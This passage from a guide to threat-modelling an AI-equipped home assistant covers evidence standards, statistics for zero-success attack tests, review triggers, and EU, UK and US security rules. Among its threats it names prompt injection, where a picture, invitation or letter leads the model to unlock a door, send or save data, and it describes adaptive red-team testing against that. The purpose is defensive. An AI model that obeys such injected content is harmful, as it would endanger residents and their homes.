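Suppose the example maker had decided that no threat may remain both critical and at least "likely". Rows A1, C2 and C4 would fail. The approver could let the product ship without long-term memory until C4 passes its test, and without reading messages aloud until the team fixes C2. Removing a feature would not resolve A1, because every function depends on the login, so the product would need passkeys before launch. B1 to B4 have no likelihood score, so they need separate limits, such as a maximum number of staff who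 can open recordings.

Microsoft also recommends setting clear "never do" boundaries. If a team cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm to someone, Microsoft treats that as a reason to rethink the feature.

### What counts as evidence

| Claim | Evidence to accept | Weak substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A1: a password alone is not enough | Logins with the correct password and no code, from a new phone | A screenshot of the login settings |
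| A3: one unit's key opens only that unit | Requests made with another unit's key, on every server | A certificate for the encrypted connection |
| B1 and B4: the camera cannot run with the light off | The circuit diagram, and measurements on a production unit | A video of the light coming on |
| B2: staff cannot browse recordings | Attempts to open clips from an ordinary staff account | A signed staff policy |
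| C1 to C4: outside content cannot trigger a harmful action | Repeated adaptive attempts, with a success rate | The model supplier's score on a fixed list of attacks |

A refusal is evidence only if the request would otherwise have worked. For A3, the tester first sends a command with the correct unit's key and confirms that the unit carries it out, then sends the same command with another unit's key. Without the first step, a server that was down for maintenance would pass the test.

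If the maker claims that hardware controls the recording light, the inspector checks on the circuit diagram that the light and the image sensor share a supply line. The inspector then runs a test program with full privileges to try to start the camera with the light off, and measures the voltage at both parts during the attempt. A video of the light coming on is weak evidence, because a software-controlled light also comes on in normal use. The record should include the circuit board's revision number, since a later, cheaper layout could put the sensor and light on separate lines.

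For prompt injection, an entry of "tested, no problems found" is almost useless. The record should give the conditions the testers worked under, the number of attempts, the number that succeeded and the model's version, because the result applies only to that version.

### What zero successes in 100 attempts means

Suppose testers try 100 times to open the door and fail every time. If each attempt has a true success rate of p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it 5 per cent of the time is

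(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After n attempts without a success, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is roughly −3. A single success in the 100 attempts would raise the limit to about 4.7 per cent.

If 3 per cent of attacks succeed and a maker has sold a million devices, one attack on each would open about 30,000 doors. Ten independent attacks on each would open doors in about 260,000 homes, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent.

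| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Homes affected in a million, at one attack each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far below these upper limits. But few teams can run 30,000 careful attempts, so testing alone will rarely show that a model is safe enough to control a million locks.

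The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks that real owners will face. A hundred copies of one letter mostly test that letter. Adaptive testers break the assumption on purpose, because they build each attempt on the last. It is safer to count each tester's whole campaign as one attempt. In rows C1 and C3, three testers failed over five days, so n is 3:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

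Given that result, almost two in three similar testers could still succeed. The rows are still defensible because they don't depend on the model resisting the attack. P9 withdraws the tools using ordinary code, which the team can test directly by sending it the calls a model would make if an attack fully succeeded. Three tools (unlock, send and save) and three kinds of outside content (a picture, an invitation and a message) give nine combinations. P9 must block all nine, including after the user has said "thanks", and those results are better evidence than thousands of unsuccessful letters.

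### Events that reopen a review

| Event | Rows to reopen | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gets a new tool, such as ordering groceries | C1 to C4 | The tests of P9, and the adaptive attempts with the new tool as the target |
| The supplier updates the model | C1 to C4 | The adaptive attempts, with fresh wording |
| A sensor gets a new use, such as detecting falls | B1 to B4, C1, C2 | The checks on the light, retention and who can watch |
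| A competitor has an incident | The row with the most similar path | That row's test, within days |
| Someone publishes a bypass | The affected row and its linked rows | The test, and the scores for expertise and preparation time |

A model update is the easiest of these changes to miss. It happens in the vendor cloud, so the device's software version stays the same and the device team may not hear about it. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of each update and keep the old version available until the tests are finished.

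A maker can use a competitor's incident as a test case for its own products. A researcher reported SharkNinja's flaw to the company only weeks after the very similar one in the DJI Romo became public. Any maker that had read about the Romo could have repeated the two-account test on its own servers with two units.

The team should also set a date for the next review in case none of these events occurs. For injection rows, a year is probably too long, given how soon SafeBreach got past Google's new defences. Three months would be a reasonable starting interval.

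### EU law: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act will make much of this work compulsory for products sold in the EU. According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal news site, the articles on the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026 and the reporting duties since 11 September 2026. The rest of the Act will apply from 11 December 2027.

#### Risk assessment

From that date, a maker must assess its product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. Under Article 13, reproduced on the legal site SpringLex, the assessment must cover effects on users' health and safety. The maker must document the assessment and update it as appropriate throughout the support period. That period is generally at least five years, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), so someone has to maintain the table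 long after the launch team has moved on.

The table also has to cover cloud services that count as part of the product. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives remote management of a smart lock and storage of a connected camera's recordings as examples. These correspond to P4 and P5 on the example device.

#### Reporting

Makers must already report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines:

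- An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware.
- A full notification within 72 hours.
- A final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

The maker sends each report once, through a single platform, to the national response team of the country where the maker has its main establishment. The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began, according to the independent guide *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026). The duty also covers products that went on sale before December 2027.

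If a maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that a criminal is using one unit's key to command other units, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Row A3 already contains the path, the harm and the linked rows, so the person on duty can write the warning without reconstructing how the system works.

Prompt injection probably falls under the duty too. The Act defines a vulnerability to include a "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover a model that follows instructions in a stranger's invitation. But active exploitation requires a malicious actor, so a researcher's demonstration on their own account would not trigger the duty.

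#### Updates that count as a new product

Some of the events that reopen a review also have legal consequences. Under the Act, the maker must establish again that the product complies after an update that amounts to a "substantial modification". Under the Commission's July guidance, as the law firm Lewis Silkin summarises it, makers should consider whether an update introduces new threat vectors or enables new attack scenarios. A recital that SpringLex reproduces gives the example of a new input element in an application. A new tool or a new use of the camera could well qualify.

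Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that even a security update can qualify if it creates risks that the original assessment did not foresee. Makers therefore benefit from assessing planned features early. An approver should give credit only for features that the table describes well enough to trace a path, because an entry such as "future tools" doesn't identify any particular risk. A court could read the Act differently, since the guidance is not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026) acknowledges.

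#### What a harmonised standard changes

A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes it, makers who follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", as the Product Compliance Institute's *EU: New EN standards for machinery* (2025) explains for machinery. Authorities then assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still challenge it.

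The first standard supporting the Act, published on 18 November 2026, sets general principles for all products, and more than 30 standards are in preparation. ETSI began the approval process for 17 of its own in August (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal, so a maker has to check there rather than rely on the standards body's own publication. ETSI's text for home assistants is still a draft, so following it gives no presumption yet.

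The delay matters more for home assistants than for most products because the Act classes them as "important", and without a harmonised standard to rely on, their makers will generally need an outside body to assess them. Even the final standard may not help with rows C1 to C4 if its threat table still omits prompt injection. The maker would then have to justify those rows with its own assessment and tests.

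### The UK regime and the US label

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. It bars makers from using shared default passwords and requires them to publish a way to report security problems and state how long the product will receive security updates. They must also supply a statement of compliance.

The UK regime does not require a threat model. A device could meet all three duties and still be vulnerable to A3 and every threat from B1 to C4, so a statement of compliance is evidence of protection against very few of the threats in the table. Ministers can add requirements by regulation, so the approver should check for amendments at each review.

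The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for connected consumer products. Its first lead administrator, UL, withdrew in December 2025, and the FCC, the US communications regulator, announced a replacement in April in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026). On 27 October, the FCC asked for comments on how to run the programme. The security controls and test methods are still undecided, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026), and the commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027.

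*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) describes a proposal that would require makers to renew their certification every three years. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks for home security cameras, baby monitors and products marketed to children. Comments close on 23 December. A three-year cycle might suit a circuit board, but a device's cloud model could change many times between renewals.

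The label would cover the phone app and the maker's servers where the device needs them, but not other companies' components outside the maker's control, such as the calendar service. Wiley also points out that the FCC declined to create a safe harbour, which would have given participating makers legal protection. A maker that displays the mark could still face a lawsuit over its security, and dated test records would help it defend its claims.

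### How reviews fail

A copied table is the easiest failure to recognise. The approver replaces the product's name with another product's and reads the rows again. If they are all still true, nobody has analysed this device. Another sign is a row about a part the device doesn't have, such as a keypad. Copying also spreads omissions, such as the missing row for prompt injection in ETSI's assistant and toy drafts.

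Ratings become outdated if nobody updates the table when the product changes. A test date earlier than the current version of the part tested can show that this has happened. The test for C1 took place on 20 November, so a model update on 1 December would make it out of date. If every row has the same new date, the approver should open a few test records, because someone may have updated the column without repeating the tests.

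A table in which every test passed at the first attempt is also suspect. Serious attempts to inject instructions into a language model through a letter usually find a weakness, so the annex should contain failures, the changes that followed and the repeated tests. If it doesn't, the testers may have stopped the first time the model refused.

The table is missing household threats if every attack path starts outside the home and only the owner is harmed. A maker can't justify leaving these threats out as unforeseeable, because the draft that the Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo circulated lists informal sharing of access credentials as a reasonably foreseeable use of a smart lock, and B1 often starts with a shared login. The approver can ask someone without an account to spend an hour with the unit and find out who can watch them. If that person can't find out, the mitigation for B1 has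 failed, even if its test record shows a pass.
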